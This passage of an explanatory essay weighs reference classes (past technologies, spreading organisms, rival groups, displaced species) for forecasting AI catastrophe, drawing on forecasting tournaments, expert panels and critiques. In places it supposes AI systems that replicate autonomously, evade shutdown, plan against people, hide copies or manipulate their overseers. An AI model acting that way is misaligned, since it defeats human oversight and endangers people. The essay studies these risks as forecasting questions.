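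These percentages are still not estimates for AI. The 4% is the risk from all the world's pathogens together, and the risk from a single new pathogen is much lower. In 2008 Kate Jones and colleagues counted 335 emergences of infectious diseases between 1940 and 2004, and none killed 1% of humanity within a decade. If AI is comparable to one new pathogen, its risk is a small fraction of 4%. If it is more like many new pathogens, with new models arriving every month and each spreading to millions of machines, the full 4% may be the better guide.

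Steinhardt uses the list differently, to look for technologies that share properties with past causes of catastrophe. He thinks being a new technology can't raise the risk much by itself, because many technologies have appeared without causing a catastrophe on this scale. The past causes were mostly natural events that were large from the start, organisms that copy themselves, and groups of people who coordinate to take land or power. AI can copy itself, adapts quickly and could learn to coordinate in far larger groups than people can. He also lists points in AI's favour, such as its possible help against famine, but thinks many technologies share these, while almost none can copy themselves and coordinate.

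From the historical record, he estimates a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity in the next 25 years, and he expects AI to add ten percentage points. The 5% follows from the list and the curve. The ten points are his own judgement of how much those shared properties matter, so another forecaster could accept every event on the list and add one point or thirty.

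## Do forecasters disagree because they start from different classes?

Changing the reference class can change a calculated risk a thousandfold. But most people who put a number on AI catastrophe read and argue about it, then choose a figure that seems right, rather than calculating one from a list of extinct mammals or past inventions. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such figures, and the forecasters' reasons for them, since 2022.

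In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the organisers rewarded 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on a follow-up study, that neither group persuaded the other much.

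Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't taken in the arguments for AI risk, and others that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The adversarial collaboration of spring 2023 was partly a test of such suspicions. The organisers recruited 11 skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned people who they expected would put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Because they picked people who disagreed, the final gap between the two groups' forecasts, 0.12% and 20%, is much wider than the gap between the tournament's typical experts and superforecasters.

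Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. By the end, both groups could state the other's best arguments well, but the skeptics' median forecast had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

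### Which claim is extraordinary?

Many of the disagreements were not specific to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues connect them to the groups' different starting points, a slowly changing world for the skeptics and displaced species for the concerned group. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they took different records as normal and so disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the skeptics, it was that humanity, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out this century, while for the concerned group it was that humanity would go on living alongside something smarter than itself.

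Some of the skeptics' expectations closely fit the tool class. They gave weight to futures in which AI stays more like a tool than an agent and affects the world much as the internet did. Participants also brought up the Industrial Revolution, the economic growth that followed earlier technologies, and false alarms such as Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

However, the groups don't divide neatly by class. A skeptic with the alias Blake used the organism class to argue that the risk is low, pointing out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but no society has tried to hunt down every last one. A concerned participant drew the opposite lesson from the same class, arguing that humans now shape most of the planet's surface and that AI's aims would shape it next. The concerned group, which supposedly started from extinct mammals, also trusted reference classes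 less than the skeptics did. Several of its members thought that base rates were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI, and preferred to argue from how AI works.

The groups also built their estimates differently. One concerned participant observed that skeptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that must all go right for it to survive. Suppose that a catastrophe needs seven steps, each with a 40% chance given the ones before it. Its probability is then

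$$0.4^7 \approx 0.16\%$$

Now suppose that survival needs three safeguards to hold, each with a 93% chance. The probability of catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.93^3 \approx 20\%$$

These figures are close to the two groups' medians, and neither calculation uses any past cases. One list describes catastrophe and the other describes its absence, so a consistent forecaster would get the same answer from either, but people seldom write out both.

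Part of the gap also depends on the exact outcome. Many skeptics thought that killing every human would be very hard, even for a powerful AI. When the organisers asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe.

The most revealing answers were about timing. The organisers asked when AI would take over from humans as the main force deciding the future, with an advantage over people at least as large as the one people held over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said never, but the median skeptic accepted that AI would eventually stand to people roughly as people stand to other animals. (Some participants didn't think this would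 necessarily be bad.)

The concerned group and the skeptics also gave fairly close estimates, 40% and 30%, for a cluster of bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. For the period before 2100, the estimates were 35% and 7.6%. Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI will stop resembling earlier technologies, and less about whether it will. The skeptics expected machines to struggle for a long time with physical work and with a last few tasks that need people. But nobody has a record of accurately forecasting four centuries ahead, and many participants said their long-range numbers were very uncertain.

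### The test that would close 5% of the gap

The organisers and participants suggested about 250 questions that would have answers, mostly by 2030, and that might change people's minds. The best shared question was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Participants estimated the chance of that conclusion, and how likely they would then consider existential catastrophe.

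Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The pair with the median effect was Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| The same, if evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% |
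| The same, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The two start 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows to 30.3 points, and if they don't, it shrinks to 19.2. Averaging the pair's chances of a yes (as a geometric mean of odds) gives 22%, so the expected gap is

$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35%.

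The two forecasters are expected to move closer together only if evaluators find no dangerous ability and Yael becomes less worried. Proof of such an ability would make them disagree more. It is still unclear whether AI has this ability, because replication tests so far have covered many of the component steps but not whether the copies could survive people trying to stop them.

A small effect was partly inevitable. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later being at 1% or above, because that alone would put today's estimate over 0.1%. So a confident skeptic has to expect nearly any test to leave their estimate about where it was.

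The test is also useful evidence about reference classes. A system that copies itself, gathers resources and evades shutdown resembles an organism or a rival more than a tool. If the skeptics' estimates were low mainly because they class AI as a tool, such a finding should bring those estimates close to the concerned group's. The median skeptic said it would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, which is still far below 20%, and Blake's estimate would barely change. One skeptic explained that models might have the abilities only in a weak form, and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards.

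Each group said it would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. If at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%. The median skeptic wouldn't change their estimate, but skeptics would take notice if superforecasters became worried. This probably reflects trust in those people's reasoning more than conformity, but it means people may partly pick up a reference class from the people they associate with.

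### When the first forecasts came due

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts, and both groups had badly underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. (In 2022 the superforecasters expected a gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.)

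Language models also beat expectations on three standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Superforecasters had given the actual results on these tests and the Olympiad an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

This looks bad for anyone who starts from a slowly changing world, but the other questions went differently. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. (Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits such a rule.)

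"The world changes slowly" was therefore a good rule for the questions overall, but not for AI. Someone who learned it from the full set would still have to decide whether AI was an exception, which is the reference class problem again.

The results also don't show whose long-range view to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. Forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its dangers. The skeptics in the collaboration already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all paid mental work by 2100, so faster progress only means that would happen sooner.

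Forecasters may have learned from their past errors. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were about right on two AI benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tests cybersecurity skills.

### The same experts, two kinds of AI

Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. If that also holds for questions about catastrophe, a lot of uncertainty would remain even if all the experts adopted the same reference class.

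In the panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panelists answered questions about a global catastrophe caused by AI under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

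| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The slow scenario resembles the tool class, and the rapid one comes close to the arrival of a more capable species. The same experts estimated the risk by 2100 for both scenarios, so differences in personality, training or social circle can't explain why it differs fivefold between the two. This is the best evidence so far that people's estimates depend on what kind of thing they take AI to be.

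The fivefold figure probably understates the contrast, because the scenarios specify what AI is like only up to 2030. An AI that is an assistant in 2030 could become much more powerful by 2060. Over the years the scenarios describe, the ratio is about 12.

On the other hand, the experts may not have changed class between scenarios. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The same argument could be made about earlier technologies such as boilers or aircraft. And if the experts had simply applied the record of large mammals to the rapid scenario, their estimates would have been far above 10%.

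The overall risk also depends on how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in 2025 the average expert gave a 28% chance to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves about half for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough because it combines average probabilities from 2025 with median risks from 2026. It is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, even though AI has since advanced faster than most of them expected. But the two surveys drew on different experts, so the difference isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried.

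The typical expert and superforecaster both thought AI would more likely than not cause an accident of the size expected from the tool class. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

#### Electricity, agriculture or the rise of humans?

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, came closer to asking about reference classes directly. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how panellists divided their probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040.

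| Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (level 8) | 35% | 34% |
| Agriculture (level 9) | 24% | 23% |
| The rise of humans (level 10) | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts put about 30% of their probability on lower levels, so the average expert spreads probability over several comparisons rather than sticking to one.

The scale, though, ranks changes by their size, regardless of whether they were good or whom they harmed. The rise of humans was very good for humans but very bad for mammoths, and an expert who puts AI at level 10 could have either outcome in mind. The 11% is therefore not the chance that AI will treat people as people treated the mammoths. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The tenth wave covered benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid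 AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy.

Panellists' comparisons also changed quickly. In summer 2025, superforecasters most often chose level 7, the level that groups AI with credit cards, as the most likely outcome. Nine months later they most often chose level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. If a starting point were a fixed part of someone's worldview, it shouldn't move this much in nine months.

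It may need to move again. In the same wave, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. That May, METR had measured a task length of just over three hours at the same success rate. If that length has since doubled every 3.6 months, the recent rate for the length of tasks that models can finish, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

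### Does the class come before the estimate?

A forecaster might choose a reference class and derive an estimate from it, or start with an estimate, perhaps based on a general feeling about technology, and then pick a class that supports it. Something else could also influence both the class and the estimate. For instance, people who trust long theoretical arguments might find both the species comparison and a high estimate natural.

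We can't tell from the collaboration whether forecasters' starting classes led to their estimates or were chosen afterwards to defend them. The organisers recruited people because of their estimates, and learned about their starting points mostly from what they wrote to defend those estimates. Skeptics and concerned people would have cited different records in either case.

The record clearly changed one forecast. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts during the project, one did so after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared. Three others cited the growing political response to AI.

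Those three are a reason for caution about everyone's explanations. People who misjudge what would change their estimates may also be wrong about how they formed them. Concerned participants had often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but some changed them substantially when governments started paying attention. In a ten-minute exercise, the concerned group also said that two escalating incidents in which AI killed people would put the risk at 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, their median was 17%.

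Forecasters who share a starting point can also disagree widely. At the end of the project, the skeptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. The highest was 20,000 times the lowest, a far larger ratio than that between the two groups' medians. The concerned group's estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%, so its lowest was only slightly above the skeptics' highest.

The choice of class probably explains some of the disagreement, since experts give quite different answers when the AI is an assistant and when it is an equal. But it seems to explain less than the contrast between steam engines and mammoths suggests. To measure the effect more directly, researchers could recruit people who had never estimated the risk and show half of them the record of past technologies and the other half the record of displaced species. Everyone would then estimate the risk. A large difference between the groups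 would show that the class can produce the estimate, but not that it had done so for someone like Blake or Yael, who had read both records and argued about them for weeks.

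## Is any class good enough, and how can several be used together?

Even if people's estimates depend on a reference class, the class may be a poor basis for them. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology that no class can support a probability of human extinction from AI, and that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. If they are right, there is little point in choosing between past technologies and extinct species as the reference class for that probability.

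### The process has to match

A past frequency is a good guide to the next case when the same sort of process produces both. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this similarity as a matter of degree. Coin tosses are at one end of their scale, because the physics hardly changes from toss to toss, and extinction from AI is far beyond the other end.

They list some comparisons people have tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. But a forecast of extinction from AI depends mostly on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They think none of these records is evidence about either question. This is clearly right about whether anyone will build it, but less clearly right about control, because feral goats and rebellious armies are at least examples of people trying to regain control of something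 that spreads or resists.

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept a forecast of asteroid risk, even though nobody has recorded an impact that caused a global catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often a large one should strike. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI forecasters have nothing similar, because the main unknowns are technical progress and how governments respond to it.

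Without a matching record or a good theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust about something so rare. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times too high. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better.

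That figure applies if the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, but hardly anyone makes that many in a lifetime.

Unaided judgement can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When researchers first mentioned some unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal thinks people based their answers on whatever numbers the wording brought to mind. The result undermines unaided guesses and supports using reference classes, since a base rate is at least a starting number that somebody chose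 for a reason.

### A problem for every kind of probability

Defining probability as a frequency creates a reference class problem, because a frequency requires a set of cases to count. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other accounts of probability have their own versions of the problem.

The classical account of probability treats the possible cases as equally likely, so the probability of an outcome depends on how the cases are divided. If the possible outcomes for AI are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is one half. If they are "extinction", "takeover", "collapse" and "none of these", it is three quarters. On the logical account, a probability is how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, which can depend on the language used to describe the evidence. On the propensity account, a probability is the tendency of some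 set-up to produce an outcome, so it depends on which features belong to the set-up. "A company releases a new model" and "a company releases a new model in a hurry to beat a rival" could have quite different tendencies.

Another option is to treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. This avoids the problem of choosing a class if any consistent set of beliefs is allowed, but then it is unclear why anyone should act on those beliefs. Once we require beliefs to reflect past frequencies, we have to say which ones. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a belief doesn't settle which objective facts ought to constrain it.

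Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. A driver's chance of a crash given their age can differ from their chance given their city without contradiction, because the two probabilities have different conditions. Similarly, the chance of catastrophe given that AI resembles earlier tools could differ from the chance given that it resembles a more capable species. This removes the puzzle about which figure is the true one, but Hájek concedes that it leaves the practical problem of deciding which figure to act on.

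A court had to choose a reference class when it sentenced Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught with 427 grams of heroin at a New York airport in 1991. A judge found that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total weight from all eight, but nobody had recorded how much he carried on the first seven. The judge estimated the total partly from what other Nigerian smugglers had carried through the same airport. But Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and an estimate based on toll collectors would have been about zero. An appeals court eventually rejected the judge's estimate.

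An insurer with a million customers is in a much better position because it can group drivers in many different ways and keep the grouping whose predictions best match the crashes that follow. The arrival of superhuman AI is an individual case, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can't solve the reference class problem for such cases, though they can reduce it when someone makes many predictions at once.

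Hájek's argument therefore helps both sides. If every probability depends on a choice of class, Narayanan and Kapoor can't dismiss estimates of AI risk just because someone had to choose one. They don't claim they can, since they say no class is ever clearly correct. But with AI, different classes lead to very different estimates, and nobody can test the choice against a long series of outcomes.

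### When a comparison ends the discussion

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to people who pick a class, announce its base rate and treat any further argument as a sign of bias.

Yudkowsky agrees that predicting from past cases is sometimes reasonable. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. It makes sense there to ignore a student's detailed plans and predict from when they usually finish. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing balls from one barrel, since the next case is about as similar to the past cases as they are to each other.

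Forecasts about AI don't meet that condition. A LessWrong user grouped belief in a technological "Singularity" with other beliefs that a new world is coming, which the user said had always been wrong. Robin Hanson looked instead at the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Growth sped up each time, and Hanson extrapolated that the next change could lead to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life, and to the point at which human design joined evolution as a source of complex things. Whichever forecast came true, people could say afterwards that AI had obviously belonged in the class that predicted it. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes, even if that makes his predictions vaguer.

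Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair, because he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He added that the inside and outside views differ in degree, and that the important question is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. This seems a good answer, because someone who reasons about "intelligence" and "self-improvement" also relies on broad concepts, and we don't know how reliable forecasts based on them are.

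Daniel Kokotajlo, who used Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for an AI takeover, wants people to stop saying "outside view". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he complains that they use the term for many things besides reference classes, including deference to experts and distrust of anything that sounds strange. He says people then give these methods a good reputation that only reference classes deserve. He prefers "analogy" when the cases are few or only loosely similar, as when people choose between treating AI as a technology and treating it as a new intelligent species.

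A set of past cases is a proper reference class if the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other. Biologists have thousands of past invasions to learn from, and these are a proper reference class for predicting what the next imported weed will do. But an AI system differs from weeds much more than weeds differ from each other. Technologies, organisms and rival human groups are all only analogies for an AI catastrophe, and none is good enough for a forecaster to rely on its base rate alone.

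### What imperfect classes are good for

Freitas-Groff agrees that a base rate should start a discussion instead of ending it. He defends using several classes by arguing that together they suggest a reasonable range and show what each estimate relies on.

titotal explains why a range would be useful. Someone who has no idea of Tanzania's population still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, which limits how wrong a guess can be. A probability of extinction has no such limits, so a guess can easily be wrong by a factor of a million. Freitas-Groff's classes suggest limits of about one in 10,000 and one in six for extinction by 2070.

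AI could be more dangerous than anything in the reference classes because it combines their properties, or safer because people design it. The lower limit from the classes is also uncertain, because estimates made by extending curves differ widely. titotal extended a curve fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to the whole human population and got a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction within fifty years, but advises against taking the figure seriously. Freitas-Groff's figure for biological attacks, which also comes from extending a curve, is nearly 200,000 times higher.

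His other claim, that classes reveal what an estimate relies on, holds up better. If someone's estimate is high only because of what humans did to large animals, a critic can ask whether AI would be like humans in the relevant ways, which is easier to argue about than a figure of 20% with no class behind it.

Freitas-Groff also suggests a way to include arguments that don't come from any class. The forecaster estimates how many times as likely a piece of evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't, and multiplies the odds of catastrophe by that ratio. With a base rate of 1%, a ratio of three raises the estimate to about 2.9%. The ratio is still a judgement, but other people can see it and dispute it.

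### Can governments do without a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's guess doesn't meet this standard. Those who want restrictions therefore have the burden of proof. They also worry that when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

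Defenders of forecasting reply that a government which refuses to use a number ends up acting on one anyway. For example, a safety rule might cost $20 billion and reduce by a tenth the chance $p$ of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. If money is all that matters, the rule is worth having when

$$0.1 \times p \times \$100\ \text{trillion} > \$20\ \text{billion}$$

which means when $p$ is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, whether or not anyone says so.

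Narayanan and Kapoor come close to using a number themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her personal estimate of 15% as optimistic, they wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. That implies they would call an estimate optimistic only at about 0.015% or below, though this isn't their own estimate of the risk. Their reply suggests that it is hard to discuss the subject without some number in mind.

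They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which avoids the problem when such policies are available. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented under the essay that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it also seems too uncertain to support that claim.

The forecaster in the example doesn't have to decide between 1% and 5%, because both are above the 0.2% threshold and lead to the same decision. The choice of class matters only when plausible classes give figures on both sides of the threshold.

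### Picking the closest class

The simplest way to deal with several classes is to use one and ignore the rest. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For advanced AI, that might be AI systems to date, but they have never caused a global catastrophe and they change every few months. A forecaster who wants a longer record has to widen the class, perhaps to all technologies or to all agents that pursue goals.

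In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng suggested that courts choose a class the way statisticians choose a model, by preferring the one that best predicts known cases without needless detail. That might work for heroin smugglers, because the police have weighed what many of them carried, but it can't work for AI catastrophes because there are no known cases to predict.

A forecaster who picks one class also ignores the chance that it is the wrong one. The rates in the rest of this section are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 0.01% if AI behaves like earlier tools, 5% if it behaves like a spreading organism and 1% if it behaves like a rival group. A forecaster thinks the tool class is the best match but isn't certain, and gives the three classes weights of 80%, 10% and 10%. The weighted average is about 0.6%, roughly sixty times the rate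 from the tool class alone.

### Two averages of the same rates

The arithmetic mean multiplies each rate by its weight and adds the results:

$$0.8 \times 0.01\% + 0.1 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 1\% \approx 0.61\%$$

Over four fifths of this comes from the organism class, even though the forecaster gave it only a tenth of the weight. The tool class, which has most of the weight, contributes less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

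The alternative is the geometric mean of odds, this time with each weight $w_i$ as a power:

$$\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

The answer is then about 0.03%, a twentieth of the arithmetic mean. The table shows how each average responds to changes.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original rates and weights | 0.61% | 0.03% |
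| Ten points of weight moved from tool to organism | 1.1% | 0.06% |
| Organism rate doubled to 10% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Tool rate cut to a hundredth | 0.60% | 0.0007% |

A forecaster who uses the arithmetic mean should therefore spend most of their effort estimating the organism class's rate and weight. The geometric mean depends heavily on whether the risk from tools is one in ten thousand or one in a million, which is probably impossible to determine.

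#### When each one is justified

The arithmetic mean is right when one of the classes is correct and the forecaster doesn't know which. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a mushroom is an edible species, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing them. There is a 10% chance that it is instead a poisonous lookalike that kills half the people who eat it. The weighted arithmetic mean gives a 5% chance of dying, so nobody should eat the mushroom. The geometric mean of the odds, with the same weights, gives about four in a million, which would make the mushroom seem safe to eat.

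The geometric mean is easier to defend when several people have thought about the same question and each knows something the others don't. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, using the example of two experts who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean is 3.2%. But in 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several methods on forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 political questions, and found that the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean.

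The geometric mean of the odds is also useful because it triples when both experts triple their odds in response to new evidence. The result is therefore the same whether they update before or after someone combines their estimates. With an arithmetic mean of their probabilities and fixed weights, the order matters. In this example, updating first gives 14.0% and averaging first gives 14.9%. The difference disappears if the forecaster also gives more weight to the expert who thought the evidence more likely.

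The tool, organism and rival-agent rates are each an estimate of how dangerous AI would be if it were that kind of thing. This makes them more like the possible species of a mushroom than like the opinions of experts, so the arithmetic mean is the better way to combine them. The comparison is imperfect because AI may be partly like a tool and partly like an organism, whereas a mushroom belongs to only one species.

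### Conditioning on properties

To allow for that, a forecaster can estimate how likely AI is to have certain properties, and then use the record of things that share them. Joe Carlsmith partly takes this approach in his argument about AI risk. He asks how likely people are to build systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation, and what would follow if they did.

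*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model with six steps. Multiplying his estimates for the steps gives a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. Users can then combine this result with outside-view arguments, such as the second species argument and the poor record of past predictions of doom, and choose how much weight to give each. Participants in a later workshop suggested giving the outside view as much weight as the six steps.

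Kokotajlo objects to combining several estimates with weights chosen by intuition. He points out that Tetlock doesn't recommend this and that forecasting tournaments haven't shown that it works. The objection also applies to the 80%, 10% and 10% weights above, because nobody could test whether AI is "10% like an organism".

Properties are better in this respect because people can test for them. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues asked both skeptics and concerned forecasters a question about replication that should have an answer by the end of 2030. Both groups could then adjust their weights.

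Tests like these should change the weights much more than waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. If ten years pass without one, the weight on the organism class should fall only from 10% to about 9.6%, because even an organism-like AI would have a 95% chance of causing no catastrophe in that time.

### When properties combine

Conditioning on properties has a difficulty of its own, because some AI systems might have a combination that is rare in the records. The forecaster in the example could divide the possibilities like this:

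| Kind of AI | Chance that AI is this kind | Chance of catastrophe if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Neither copies itself nor plans against people | 80% | 0.01% |
| Copies itself but doesn't plan against people | 9% | 5% |
| Plans against people but doesn't copy itself | 9% | 1% |
| Does both | 2% | ? |

The first three rows add up to about 0.55%. The best-known newcomers with both properties were humans, and the record of what they did to large animals covers only one such species. So the last rate has to come from an assumption about how the two properties interact.

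If planning made no difference to something that already copies itself, the missing rate, for systems that do both, would be 5% and the total about 0.65%. If each property instead multiplies the odds by as much as it does alone, copying raises them about 500-fold and planning about 100-fold, which makes the missing rate 84% and the total 2.2%. Planning might also make the system safer, because a planner can accept a deal or see that it would lose a fight. If the missing rate were therefore 1%, the total would be 0.57%.

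An interaction is plausible in either direction. The goats on Raoul Island were hard to remove even though they had only learned to avoid hunters, and a system that could predict where people would search might hide a copy somewhere else. But every extra copy gives people another chance to catch and study the system.

The order in which AI acquires the properties could also matter. People at the workshop on Carlsmith's model thought a system that understood its situation before it could plan well might try to manipulate people and get caught, which would serve as a warning. A system with dangerous skills but little understanding or ability to plan might still do one terrible thing, such as releasing a biological weapon.

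The chance that AI has both properties is also uncertain. In the table, AI has an 11% chance of copying itself and an 11% chance of planning against people. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1.2%. But the same advances in training might produce both abilities, and if they always came together, the chance would be 11%. The total could then be from 0.1% to 9%, depending on the missing rate.

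Forecasters have made this mistake with ordinary events. In 2015, titotal recalls, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate strong enough to survive one stage is probably more likely than average to survive the next, so multiplying six 50% chances together gives too low a figure.

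### Weights that change

The weights also have to describe the AI systems that will exist during the forecast period, which may be very different from today's. Someone who thinks AI is currently 80% likely to behave like a tool can't use that weight for 2050 without assuming that AI will stop changing. That would be a strange assumption, because the length of tasks that models can finish has recently doubled every few months.

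With the original three classes and fixed weights, the chance of a catastrophe over three decades is about 1.8%. If the weight on the tool class fell to 50% in the second decade and 20% in the third, with the other two classes sharing the rest equally, the chance would be over 4%. More than half of that risk would come in the third decade.

A forecaster could also have reason to shift weight towards the tool class. GPT-6 Astra had a clean record in OpenAI's test of whether it stays within an authorised target. If that reflects better training, the forecaster should put less weight on the rival-agent class for that model. But a forecast to 2100 depends mostly on later models.
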